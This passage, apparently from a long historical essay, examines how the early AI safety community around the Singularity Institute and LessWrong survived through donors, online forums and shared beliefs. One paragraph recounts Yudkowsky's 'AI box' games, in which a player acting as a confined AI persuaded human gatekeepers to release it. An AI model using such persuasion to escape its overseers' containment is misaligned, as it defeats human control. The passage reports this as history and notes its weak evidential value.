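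AI safety doesn't divide neatly into donors and beneficiaries, because human extinction would include the donors. Everyone would benefit from preventing it, but the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people have little reason to pay for a benefit they will share in anyway. The very rich are a partial exception, since one of them can visibly change what a tiny organization can do. One would therefore expect a cause like this to depend on a few large donors.

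Other sociologists thought the theory went too far. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, kept resources as one factor alongside discontent and political opportunity, and argued that how well a group is organized matters most. A University of Wisconsin sociology reading list, *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, calls some of the 1977 hypotheses "clearly wrong" and others "quite useful".

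The case for donors is nevertheless strong. The Singularity Institute raised very little from the general public. In 2011 Louie Helm, who worked there, asked LessWrong readers to help with its page on the fundraising site Causes, which had brought in $9,606.01, ranking the institute about 350th among the site's causes. Peter Thiel had given thirteen times as much in a single year. On this view, a few people who had made money in technology turned a hobby into an institution, and it needed their support to remain one. Even Taylor's example of a movement in abeyance had a patron. Alva Belmont, a rich suffragist, paid for the National Woman's Party's headquarters, and Belmont House was named after her.

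### What the tax filings show

Most of what outsiders know about the institute's early finances comes from Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader who went through its tax forms for 2002 to 2009 while considering a donation. Reinhart had expected to find many small donors, but admitted in *SIAI*, named after the institute's initials, to having been "out to lunch" about that.

From 2002 to 2004, the institute filed the short form for small charities and paid Yudkowsky a yearly grant for AI research rather than a salary. It ended 2004 with $32,445.76, less than six months' pay for a programmer in California.

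The 2005 form implies a balance of $165,284 at the end of that year, but the 2006 form starts from $95,105. Reinhart attributes the difference to about $70,000 of program expenses that the institute left out of its 2005 sums, which would make the lower figure right. Even the lower figure is almost triple the balance a year earlier.

Donations rose sharply in 2006, which Reinhart attributes to new large donors. The institute began paying its officers salaries, and total officer pay jumped. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000. The institute ran a surplus in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, when it seems to have been spending money left over from 2007.

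The next year it lost $118,803 to theft. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which takes its figures from tax forms, lists net assets (what the institute owned minus what it owed) of $439,831 at the end of 2010, after a surplus of $270,229 that year. The institute must therefore have started 2010 with about $169,600. Without the theft it would have had about $288,400, so the thieves took roughly two-fifths of its savings.

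The first reports understated the loss. A December 2009 police notice quoted in Timelines put it at $51,000. The institute pressed criminal charges, and in 2012 it won court judgments requiring both former employees to repay everything they had taken. By that summer it had recovered only several thousand dollars.

ProPublica has full figures from 2010 onward. The last column below divides the institute's net assets by its average monthly spending that year.

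| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year's end | Months of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $644,669 | $439,831 | 8 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $955,744 | $430,443 | 5 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 | 7 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 | 30 |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 | 28 |

In 2011 Reinhart warned that the institute could not survive a year on its reserves and urged it to save more. Its reserves did not cover a year's spending until 2013, when donations rose and spending fell by almost half after the sale of the Summit. The institute also received about $698,000 from selling assets in 2012 and 2013, probably including the Summit. For nearly all of the years of little public attention, a few months of poor fundraising would have forced it to cut staff.

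### If the three largest donors had left

Zahra, Thiel and Cartmell probably gave at least 52 percent of the institute's donations in 2007, and perhaps a good deal more. Reinhart reports that donations grew steadily in these years, so the 2007 total was probably lower than the institute's whole income in 2009, which was about $625,000. The three donors' gifts would have been 65 percent of the institute's income if it took in $500,000 in 2007, and 81 percent if it took in $400,000.

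The start of 2010 is a better date for estimating how long the institute could have lasted without income, because its savings then are known. It spent $644,669 that year, or about $53,700 a month. At that rate, its savings of $169,600 would have lasted just over three months.

A more realistic case is that only the largest donors leave. Suppose the institute had lost 65 percent of its 2010 donations but kept its other income, most of which came from the Summit. It would have taken in about $423,500 and fallen about $18,400 a month short of its spending, and its savings would have covered the shortfall for nine months. If it had lost 52 percent, its savings would have lasted nearly seventeen months.

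These calculations assume that nobody cut costs or found new donors, but the staff would have done both. The institute's savings at the start of 2010 could have paid Yudkowsky's salary of about $80,000 for two years, even if every donor had left. So losing its patrons would probably have shrunk the institute to one or two people rather than closed it. It would have lost its fellows and most of its staff, and with them much of what made it an organization rather than one man's project. In Taylor's terms, it might have preserved the ideas but would have been much worse at holding a network together.

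### Why rich donors needed small ones

Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, first supported the institute through a matching campaign. He promised to match up to $100,000 in donations made from December 20, 2005, to February 19, 2006, and the campaign reached that limit. He joined the institute's board of advisors six days before the campaign closed. Thiel and the other donors gave $200,000 in total, about six times what the institute had in the bank at the end of 2004. Half of that came from people other than Thiel, which weakens the view that one patron rescued the institute.

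Matching campaigns also suit American tax law. A public charity is normally supposed to get at least a third of its support from the public, and gifts from any one donor count toward that third only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. A charity that falls too far short can lose its status and face stricter rules. Thiel could easily have afforded the institute's whole budget, but if he had paid it all, the institute would have struggled to remain a public charity. The rich donors therefore needed other people to give too, even if the amounts were small.

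In May 2007 the institute announced a larger campaign, with $400,000 in matching funds. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described it as backed by Thiel, but according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile of his charity, he provided half of the matching money. That would be $200,000, but the tax forms record a gift of $125,000 from him that year. He may have paid the rest later, or the campaign may have fallen short.

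The next campaign is some of the best evidence for the importance of donors. In early 2010, soon after the institute discovered the theft, it offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. Just before the February 28 deadline, Khan (2010) reported in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge* that supporters had given $88,160, which the matching donors had promised to double to $176,320. The thieves had taken two-fifths of the institute's savings, and this total more than replaced the loss within about four months of its discovery.

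Two other donors, Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, backed the campaign of December 2010 and January 2011, which matched gifts up to $125,000. Evans was a longtime supporter. *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* introduced Tallinn, of Skype, as "a more recent donor". Tallinn lived in Estonia and said the institute was "worth following" across ten time zones because he had found no organization on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously. The following summer, about twenty backers jointly funded the match for another $125,000 campaign. They included Zahra and Cartmell, who had made large gifts in 2007.

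Thiel remained an important donor until 2015. Live Forever Club puts his foundation's gifts to the institute at more than $1,627,000 in all. The institute received nearly $5 million in donations from 2010 to 2014, so the foundation would have supplied only about a third of that even if it had made all its gifts in those five years. Its actual share must have been smaller, unless Thiel was also giving large sums under his own name. By the end of the low-attention years, he was one of several large donors. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists everyone who has given it at least $500,000, including Tallinn, Evans and the Thiel Foundation.

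MIRI still relied on large gifts after its donor base broadened. In January 2014 Jed McCaleb, who created the payment network Ripple, donated cryptocurrency worth $500,000, equal to about 40 percent of that year's donations. But MIRI no longer needed Thiel in particular. Its donations rose to $1,584,114 in 2015, the year his support ended. By then *Superintelligence* had made it much easier to raise money for the subject, so this does not show that the institute could have done without him in 2007.

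### Five years before the money

The main problem with the donor explanation is timing. Thiel's first campaign began more than five years after the institute's founding. In those years Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, an early and very long attempt to design a safe goal system. Much of the other work was unpaid. The institute appointed a volunteer coordinator in 2002, and Michael Anissimov volunteered for two years before he became advocacy director.

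The institute asked for donations as soon as it had tax-exempt status in April 2001, announcing that it would take checks, credit cards or PayPal. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* preserves the notice. PayPal was Thiel's company, but Thiel himself did not donate until long afterward. Few people donated in the early years, judging by the balance at the end of 2004.

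Someone who favors the donor explanation can answer that there was a patron from the start. According to the institute's tax forms for 2002 to 2005, no public funds went into Yudkowsky's research grants, because he was an officer. The money seems likely to have come from Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the institute who had been an internet entrepreneur. If so, Yudkowsky could work on AI full time because one fairly rich friend believed in him. But this changes the explanation a good deal, because McCarthy and Zald were writing about supporters whom an organization recruits from outside, not its founders.

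The later donors had to learn about AI risk before they could pay anyone to work on it. Tallinn's case is the clearest, though accounts of it differ. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn 2020), a profile in *Fortune*, traces his concern to his early investment in DeepMind. But Tallinn told Karnofsky in 2011 that he had learned of the problem from the Singularity Institute. His own account is better evidence because he gave it within about a year of his first donations, nine years before the profile. If he was right, the institute's ideas attracted one of its most important patrons. A few later patrons found it through Yudkowsky's fan fiction.

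Reinhart is a smaller example. He had read on LessWrong about the visiting fellows program and a rationality training camp, pledged to pay for someone to attend, and then spent his spare time going through eight years of the institute's tax forms. By the end he had decided to give more than he had pledged. McCarthy and Zald would count him as a resource, but the institute attracted him by publishing essays and running a forum.

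Money therefore explains the institute's size after 2006 much better than its existence. Without large gifts, the institute would not have had four full-time employees in 2011, and probably would have had no fellows. Even without them, Yudkowsky would very likely have kept writing about AI, as he had since he was seventeen.

### What the donors did to the agenda

Anyone who depends on a few rich donors has a reason to work on what those donors like. For the Singularity Institute, this dependence most visibly affected its location. Reinhart suggested that it move somewhere cheaper, and commenters on his first draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), argued about the idea. One thought that the staff mostly wrote philosophical essays, which they could do anywhere. Another replied that the institute would never have won Thiel's support if it had stayed in Atlanta, and would lose it by leaving California.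 That commenter compared it to the foundation behind Wikipedia, which moved from Florida to San Francisco and began to receive multimillion-dollar gifts a year or two later. The institute's move to California ten months before Thiel's first campaign fits that argument, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Donors also gained formal power. The Singularity Institute's large donors had closer ties to it than the "isolated" supporters McCarthy and Zald described, who only send money. After the theft, according to a well-informed commenter on Reinhart's post, three major recent donors sat on its five-person board alongside Vassar and Yudkowsky. Board members could check the bank accounts online at any time, and they reviewed the transactions every month. The three donors could together have outvoted the founder and the president on anything. Evans was chairing the board by 2014.

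There is little sign that they used this power to change the research. In 2007 the institute asked for money to develop "safe, stable self-improving systems", almost the same words as the purpose on its tax form that year. In an announcement quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), it described AI to donors as both an "opportunity" and a "risk". It had also just put Kurzweil on its board of directors. This appealed to people who wanted the singularity to happen, as Thiel did. The institute may have kept building AI on its list of purposes for so long partly because its donors were enthusiasts. But Yudkowsky had held the same hopes before he had any rich donors, so the emphasis may have been his own.

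The years after 2010 are a better test, because the institute turned from OpenCog and the Summit to mathematics, and so away from what Thiel apparently wanted. If he was trying to steer it toward building AI, he failed. His support still continued until 2015, when the institute could afford to lose it.

In private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, according to recordings obtained by *The Washington Post*, Thiel described the Antichrist of the twenty-first century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. He had no such quarrel with Yudkowsky in 2006, when both men were looking forward to the singularity and Yudkowsky wanted to build a safe superintelligence rather than prevent one. Still, the later remarks suggest that the two had been far apart, and that Thiel was probably never paying for quite the same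 cause Yudkowsky was pursuing.

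## The view that online forums and friendships kept it going

The Singularity Institute had little money for most of its first five years, but it had readers. Yudkowsky was already arguing about machine intelligence on email lists, which cost almost nothing to run, before the institute existed. In March 1999 he started his own, the Singularitarian list. According to Timelines, its members first heard about "The Plan to Singularity" that September, ten months before he and the Atkinses founded the institute.

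That order of events is the main support for the view that forums mattered most. On this view, the institutes and donors grew out of an existing conversation among people who enjoyed it enough to continue for free. A forum could also reach people a small office never would. A student in a town where nobody else cared about the subject could read the arguments, reply and get to know the people who wrote them.

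### Communities that outlast their organizations

Sociologists often use the term "free spaces" for settings where people who have not yet organized can talk openly and think about acting together. In 1999 the American sociologist Francesca Polletta warned that the term lumps together structures that help movements in different ways. The Black churches of the American South were existing communities with dense ties, so they could supply the civil rights movement with trusted leaders and many participants. The Highlander Folk School in Tennessee trained activists from many towns and put them in touch with one another, but it had no congregation to call on. In the women-only groups of the late 1960s, members tried to practice the equality they wanted in the rest of society, and developed new demands in the process. Calling a forum a free space therefore explains little unless we also say what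 the forum supplied.

*Social movement communities and cycles of protest* (Staggenborg, 1998) is a study of one such community, the women's movement in Bloomington, Indiana, over more than twenty years. Staggenborg used newsletters, newspapers and interviews with 38 past and present activists. About a third of Bloomington's 90,000 residents were students, and most of the students left after a few years, so organizations there had trouble lasting.

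By the mid-1970s, the women's liberation group in Bloomington, Indiana, had dissolved, the women's center had closed and the feminist newsletter had stopped. The local chapter of NOW faded away in 1976. Indiana ratified the Equal Rights Amendment the next year, after activists in Bloomington and elsewhere had given up on persuading hostile legislators and worked to elect new ones, partly through the Democratic Party. Staggenborg found that a network of activists did this without a movement organization in charge.

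The movement declined again in the 1980s, and this time it survived mainly through groups and activities that were not very political: a feminist bookstore, a yearly music festival, a chorus, several writers' groups and a softball team. Friendships connected the people in these groups, and many of the same women turned up when somebody organized a march or a clinic needed escorts. In years when no movement organization could run the annual Take Back the Night march, two established institutions, a university office and a women's shelter, kept it going.

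Staggenborg writes that a loose community could produce a burst of activity when a court ruling threatened abortion rights, but could not sustain a long campaign. It also depended heavily on particular people. The bookstore's manager informally counseled many customers, and when she left town in 1992 the store stopped being a gathering place and later closed. Some newcomers had felt unwelcome there even in its best years.

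In passages that Kaftan quotes, the British sociologist Paul Bagguley argues that Taylor's theory is hard to apply to movements without extensive formal organizations, because she focused on formal ones. He also thought that informal networks risk "going beyond abeyance, and ceasing to exist", and that some formal organizations are better at carrying a movement through a quiet period. If he is right, a cause that existed mainly on mailing lists and blogs should have been fragile.

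### From the Extropians' list to LessWrong

The Extropians' list was the closest equivalent the AI risk groups had to Polletta's churches. Its members already knew one another and took machine intelligence seriously, so Yudkowsky did not have to explain why they should care. But they had not gathered because of AI risk, and they had many other interests, such as life extension and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them).

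SL4 was narrower. Its name came from the top level, four, of Yudkowsky's scale of how much strange technology a person can contemplate without alarm. It was meant for people who already accepted that superintelligence was possible. This is close to what Taylor meant by exclusiveness, though the only barrier was a reader's patience with the subject. The institute used SL4 much as a university department uses a seminar. In April 2002, for example, Yudkowsky used it to announce a draft of a long paper on general intelligence.

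He also made the subject entertaining. In the "AI box" experiments, he played an AI shut inside a computer and exchanged typed messages with another person, the gatekeeper, whom he tried to persuade to let it out. Timelines records three of these games between 2002 and 2005, and the gatekeeper released the AI in all three. The games are poor evidence about real AI systems, since Yudkowsky played the AI each time and did not publish the conversations, but they gave people who followed the subject something to argue about for years. The gatekeeper in the third game, in August 2005, was Carl Shulman, who by early 2011 was working for the institute.

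Only subscribers were likely to read either list. Hanson's Overcoming Bias, which FHI sponsored, was a public blog about why people believe false things. It attracted readers who were interested in economics or psychology and had never heard of Friendly AI. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued there at length over how suddenly AI might overtake humanity. The institute published the debate as an ebook in 2013, so newcomers could still follow it. Taylor thought an abeyance structure should preserve a movement's goals and tactics, and the blogs similarly preserved arguments.

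On LessWrong, Yudkowsky's readers began writing essays of their own. From February 2009 anyone could open an account, post an essay and receive votes and comments. In its review of that year's work, the institute described the site as providing recruits and "a home for an intellectual community". It expected readers to learn about biased thinking first, and then to apply what they learned to charity and AI.

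This indirect approach has a parallel in Bloomington. Staggenborg borrows a distinction from the sociologist Paul Lichterman between people who become active on behalf of a community they already belong to and people whose activism is part of their own development. The first group tends to stop when the crisis ends, while the second tends to carry on even after a particular organization folds, because the organization was never their only reason for taking part. When Bloomington's NOW chapter revived around 1980, its president was a therapist who ran meetings so that members felt good about being there, and they came back. Many people likewise joined LessWrong to think more clearly, which gave them a reason to stay even when the Singularity Institute was doing badly, as it was in 2009 when it discovered the theft.

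But people of this sort can also move to a different cause, as some feminists did when they joined the peace movement in the 1980s. Staggenborg also cites a warning from Steven Buechler, who developed the idea of movement communities, that a community becomes a subculture if it stops trying to advance the movement's goals. LessWrong was always at some risk of this, since a person could spend years there discussing probability and procrastination without doing anything about AI.

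Few people outside the field had heard of AI risk in 2010, but the subculture around it was already distinctive enough for an outsider to parody in a novel. In June that year, sixteen months after LessWrong opened, the Australian writer Greg Egan published *Zendegi*, which includes a website called Overpowering Falsehood and a "Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project". Timelines traces them to the two blogs and to the institute's work on Friendly AI.

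### How readers became staff and donors

The community reached its most unlikely readers through fan fiction. Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* free, in installments, from February 28, 2010, to March 14, 2015. In the story, Harry, raised by a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. It teaches many of the ideas in the Sequences and says little directly about AI. Readers who wanted more could go on to LessWrong, and from there to the institute.

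Timelines reports that several of the institute's larger donors first came across it through the story. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings on AI risk and the fan fiction as formative in their decision to join the field. These accounts come from people who did join, and presumably far more readers enjoyed the story without getting involved. But the story required no staff apart from its author, and it seems to have brought in more people than any of the institute's official publications.

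Two of the institute's directors came to it through LessWrong. Muehlhauser ran a blog about atheism, then posted long, heavily referenced essays on LessWrong before he became an intern at the institute. Nate Soares, a software engineer, worked through the institute's recommended textbooks in 2013 and reviewed them on LessWrong. He attended one of the institute's research workshops that December, joined the staff in 2014 and became executive director in 2015. Neither man had a background in AI research that would have brought him to the institute's attention, but the forum let them show what they could do before anyone had to pay them.

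Many of the visiting fellows came by the same route. The applicants had been writing in public for months, so the organization did not need to run a search on that scale, which its four full-time employees could not have done.

Surveys of LessWrong's users give a rough idea of how many people the AI safety community could draw on. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the site's most popular writers, ran most of the early ones. Fewer than 200 people answered in 2009, but 1,090 did in 2011 and 1,636 in 2013. Overcoming Bias and the fan fiction were among the most common ways respondents had found the site. The respondents were volunteers, and the keenest users were probably the most likely to fill in a long questionnaire, so the results describe the site's core users better than its readers in general.

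Even this core did not rank AI first among the risks. Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100, and in these years more respondents chose an engineered pandemic than unfriendly AI. Unfriendly AI got roughly one answer in seven, which in 2013 would have been a little over 200 people. By Buechler's standard, most of LessWrong was a subculture with a movement community inside it. But those 200 people far outnumbered the few dozen who were working on the problem, and many of the other respondents had at least read the arguments and could change their minds later.

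The forums depended partly on the institutes, though, which weakens the case that forums kept the community going. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences while the Singularity Institute was paying him. If he had needed another job and written the essays at night, a thousand or so people might not have gathered around them. The argument for forums is strongest for the years before 2006, when the institute had little to offer except conversation, and large donations cannot explain how the community survived those years.

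### LessWrong's slump and relaunch

Bagguley's warning nearly came true for LessWrong, but only after the low-attention years. Yudkowsky finished the Sequences in 2009 and gradually wrote less for the site. Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013, and many readers followed him there. Others moved their discussions to Facebook, Tumblr or personal blogs. By 2015 and 2016, few of the best-known writers still posted on LessWrong, and former daily users were calling it dead.

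Their network had survived. Former users had begun to describe themselves as a diaspora, and in 2016 the survey's organizers also sent it to people who had moved to other sites. About 3,000 responded, nearly twice as many as in 2013. The increase was partly due to the wider invitation, so the community may not have grown, but the responses show that thousands of people still felt connected to LessWrong when hardly anyone was writing there.

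This had happened before on a smaller scale. SL4 grew quiet once its members had blogs to read, and the Singularitarian list is now almost forgotten. Each time, the people moved and took their arguments and friendships with them. People who gather at a bookstore can't move so easily, because a new store needs premises and a manager, and in Bloomington nobody was able to replace the one that closed. One of the town's feminist email networks was more durable. It had about 200 subscribers in the early 1990s, and when the graduate student who had built it up quit, other students took over.

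The informal network survived the slump, but it took a small organization with a budget to give it a common meeting place again. That is roughly what Bagguley would have predicted about the advantages of formal bodies. A small team under Oliver Habryka took over LessWrong in 2017, wrote new software for it and opened a test version that September. The new site replaced the old one in March 2018. The team did this work as a job, and donors paid for it.

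The slump is also a less severe test than it appears. By 2015 *Superintelligence* had come out, donors were more generous and there were several organizations to work for. A person who lost touch with LessWrong could still meet the same people at work or at an effective altruism conference. If the site had emptied in 2010, the institute would have lost its main source of recruits, and the site's readers would have had no comparable network of employers and conferences to keep them in touch. Nobody knows whether the community would have survived that.

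### Friendship, stigma and insularity

By the early 2010s, readers of LessWrong were also meeting regularly in person in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other cities, and some of them rented houses together. For someone who had moved across the country to live with other readers, losing interest in the subject would have meant losing touch with friends and possibly looking for a new place to live.

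Little research exists on how much these friendships mattered at the time. The closest is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), a study of the present community by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. They began in 2022 by looking at who received grants from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They then studied forecasting, safety research, prize competitions and online community-building, which included web forums and career advice. Ahmed also interviewed people in the field.

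They concluded that people who had come to AI safety by several routes now formed one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. The community's activities reinforce one another. For example, a student may find a forum, take career advice from a related website, enter a competition and then publish research on the same forum. Because members also work in technology companies, universities and policy organizations, the community does not depend on any one of these to keep its ideas in circulation.

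Ahmed said more about friendship in interviews. She said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that one of the main things people seemed to want was a community where they could discuss these ideas "without being stigmatized". She had met people who wore effective altruism merchandise but told her they did not really identify as effective altruists. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. If that was also common before 2014, some of the people who stayed through the years of little attention may have cared more about the community than the cause.

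Such a refuge may well have been common in the early years, when the stigma was worse, because a refuge matters more to people with fewer other places to talk. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written the subject off as "very fringe". But the study cannot show how common it was. Ahmed and her colleagues began their work when the field had more money than ever before, and they started with people who had received some of it. Competitions with large prizes could not have sustained anyone in 2003. The researchers also did not seek out people who had drifted away from SL4 or LessWrong, who would be the best witnesses to whether friendship kept the others there.

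Ahmed's account also gives reason for concern, because the group she describes is tight-knit and insular, and much of the research on its forums does not go through peer review. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on her study to warn of an epistemic monoculture, in which everyone relies on the same assumptions and nobody is in a position to notice a mistake. It also notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a much more hostile paper about the neglect of anti-Black racism in AI safety, likewise calls the community "dynamic, yet insular" and says that it developed mainly outside universities.

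Transformer's article describes AI safety researchers in the Bay Area and London who live with, date and work beside one another. The publication has little obvious reason to exaggerate how insular the field is, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Choosing acquaintances is a sensible way for a tiny group to save time, but it also means that people without the right friends have to work harder to get in.

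In 2023 Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. One of the common answers was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The Singularity Institute's staff had instead held back because they feared helping somebody build a dangerous system. They could accept that decision partly because they got quick, detailed comments on LessWrong from people who already took the problem seriously. Researchers without such a forum would have had to persuade a journal's reviewers or do without readers.

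## The view that shared beliefs kept it going

On this view, the early groups lasted because of what their members believed about the future, and they would have found some way to continue without offices, patrons or forums. Friendship helps explain why people stayed on a mailing list, but Yudkowsky thought the work should not depend on having company. He wrote in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) that if all the other supporters died in "a tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on alone.

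Yudkowsky published the essay in January 2000, six months before he co-founded the Singularity Institute, and revised it in April 2001. "Singularitarian" had previously meant someone who thinks a singularity will happen. He redefined it to mean someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about.

He gave two main reasons for doing this work, compassion and survival. About 150,000 people died every day, he wrote, and a superintelligence might end death, poverty and cruelty for good. He also expected somebody to build either a superweapon or a superintelligence eventually, and he wanted the superintelligence to come first because it could have a conscience. He added that because he was trying to end all suffering, he no longer felt guilty about living comfortably in a rich country. Someone who feels that way can keep working without much encouragement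 from the press or academics.

Yudkowsky applied the same independence to money. Suppose Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out a plan, and Bob hires Carol to do the programming. Yudkowsky thought none of them owed the others gratitude or obedience, because all three were pursuing their own goal. He admitted the idea was controversial and "a potential rather than an actuality", so it is better evidence of how he hoped people would behave than of how they did.

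### How neglect became a reason to stay

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to put the chance of such a disaster below 25 percent. Scholars had written less about these risks than about the dung fly, but he argued that even a 1 percent chance would deserve serious attention because so much was at stake.

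Bostrom had several explanations for the neglect. The worst dangers came from technologies that did not exist yet, the subject crossed many academic disciplines, and people found it depressing. Reducing the risk would benefit everyone, including future generations, so no single person or country had enough reason to pay for it. If he was right, people would have ignored the danger whether or not it was real, so a believer could decide that the world's indifference was not evidence against the belief. This made the indifference easier to bear, but it also removed one of the usual signs of being mistaken.

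Yudkowsky's chapter on AI for FHI's book on global catastrophic risks went further. In a draft from August of that year, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he had found no major works on the subject to cite, and he called the group dealing with existential risks "presently tiny". He thought it more likely that nobody would get around to working out how to build a safe AI in time than that building one was impossible. Readers who agreed could easily conclude that they personally needed to work on the problem.

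AI also seemed more neglected than other threats to human survival. A commenter on *Other existential risks*, a LessWrong post, noted that governments had ordinary reasons to prevent nuclear war and climate change, which would do enormous harm even if many people survived. Work on those problems therefore reduced the risk of extinction as a side effect. People had done very little comparable work on AI, even in the field's early days, when researchers were fairly confident of success.

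### A worked example

Expected value is the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. Suppose humanity could survive on Earth for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time, each living for a hundred years. That would be ten million populations of ten billion, or 10<sup>17</sup> lives. Now suppose one researcher's career lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. The expected gain is 10<sup>17</sup> × 10<sup>−12</sup>, or 100,000 lives, compared with about 2,000 for a doctor who saved one life a week for forty years.

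Ridicule makes surprisingly little difference to this comparison. If nearly everyone thinks the researcher's argument is nonsense, and the researcher accepts a 95 percent chance that these critics are right, the expected gain falls to 5,000 lives, still more than twice the doctor's total. Medicine becomes the better choice only if the chance that the argument is sound falls to about 2 percent.

A new researcher adds more to a field that few people work on. If each doubling of the number of researchers reduces the risk from AI by the same amount, the 31st researcher contributes about a thousand times as much as the 30,001st. The first few people in a field may waste a lot of effort because they have no colleagues to correct them, and early AI safety researchers also had no advanced AI to study. But anyone who accepts the assumption about doubling still has a reason to prefer a neglected subject.

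The weak point of the argument is its assumption that a career would lower the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and the true figure might be zero or negative. If a career is just as likely to raise the risk by that amount as to lower it, the expected gain is zero, however many people might live in the future.

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste," Bostrom considered a related choice between speed and safety and concluded that safety mattered far more. If humanity could one day settle other galaxies, every year of delay would prevent an enormous number of possible lives, which seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. But a civilization that could last a billion years would lose only 1 percent of its future to a delay of ten million years, about the same as the expected loss from adding one percentage point to the chance of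 early extinction. People can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades, so even a small reduction in risk is worth waiting for.

Bostrom's conclusion about charity won over at least some readers outside the institutes. Peter (2007), a blogger who called himself a "somewhat libertarian stock market speculator", recommended the paper in a post titled *Astronomical Waste* and endorsed its claim that philanthropy should go mainly toward preventing extinction. Bostrom had used "astronomical waste" for the loss caused by delay, but Carl Shulman and others later used it for the loss that extinction would cause, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*.

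### From hurrying AI to warning about it

In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted AI to be developed quickly. His email announcing the "Plan to Singularity", *SITE* (2000), gave a target date of 2010, assuming that work began soon. He wanted open-source AI development to spark a whole industry. In *The Plan to Singularity* itself he wrote, "I intend to spend my life making it real." An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, quotes an early forecast from the institute that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

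He was in a hurry partly because he feared nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a short global war. He thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity "as fast as possible". He was prepared to defend a superintelligence that would kill everyone, himself included, because he thought dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. He had once been sure that a superintelligence would be highly ethical, and expected its ethics to look something like kindness. By the April 2001 version of the *Principles*, he was less sure that people would recognize its ethics as kindness, but he kept the passage about moving as fast as possible. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, from the same year, he treated building a mind and making sure it would benefit the world as separate problems.

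In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky described the decisive moment, in late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw what they would have done. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a guide to his essays about this period, dates the end of the process to 2003. He was still working out what a safe AI should aim at in May 2004, when he joked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that the document would be good until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. The insight came in two days. By 2006 he was warning that the greatest danger of AI was that people would conclude too early that they understood it, which also describes his own position in 2000.

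Bostrom's views changed less, but he too had favored getting superintelligence early. In 2002 he thought it could advise humanity on policy and help defend against nanotechnology. Neither man began with AI as his greatest fear. Among the sudden disasters that might cause extinction, Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might be living in.

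Yudkowsky gave up his timetable and his trust that great intelligence would bring kindness, but he kept believing that somebody would eventually build a superintelligence, that it would decide humanity's future, and that he should spend his life on the problem. The expected-value argument for that work was equally strong before and after, because the number of lives at stake was the same and only his view of how to save them had changed. Belief in the stakes can therefore explain why he kept working, but not what he worked on. If he was right in 2003, some of his most enthusiastic work in 2000 slightly increased the danger.

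His opposition to banning technology lasted much longer. In the *Principles* he compared suppressing dangerous technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tires. According to MIRI (2025), technical research was the institute's main work until about 2022, when it turned to warning about the race to build superintelligence. MIRI describes that research, from 2000 on, as an attempt to make such AI possible without a catastrophe. This description fits its first year less well, because its founder's main worry then was that AI would arrive too late.

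A reversal like this could have destroyed a larger movement. Alice Paul could hardly have kept the National Woman's Party if she had turned against the Equal Rights Amendment. Yudkowsky had far fewer followers to lose, and he had told them they could reject most of his principles without losing their standing. He had also written that "That's stupid" should take priority over any ideology. Admitting a large mistake may even have improved his reputation among people who admired that attitude.

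### What effective altruism added

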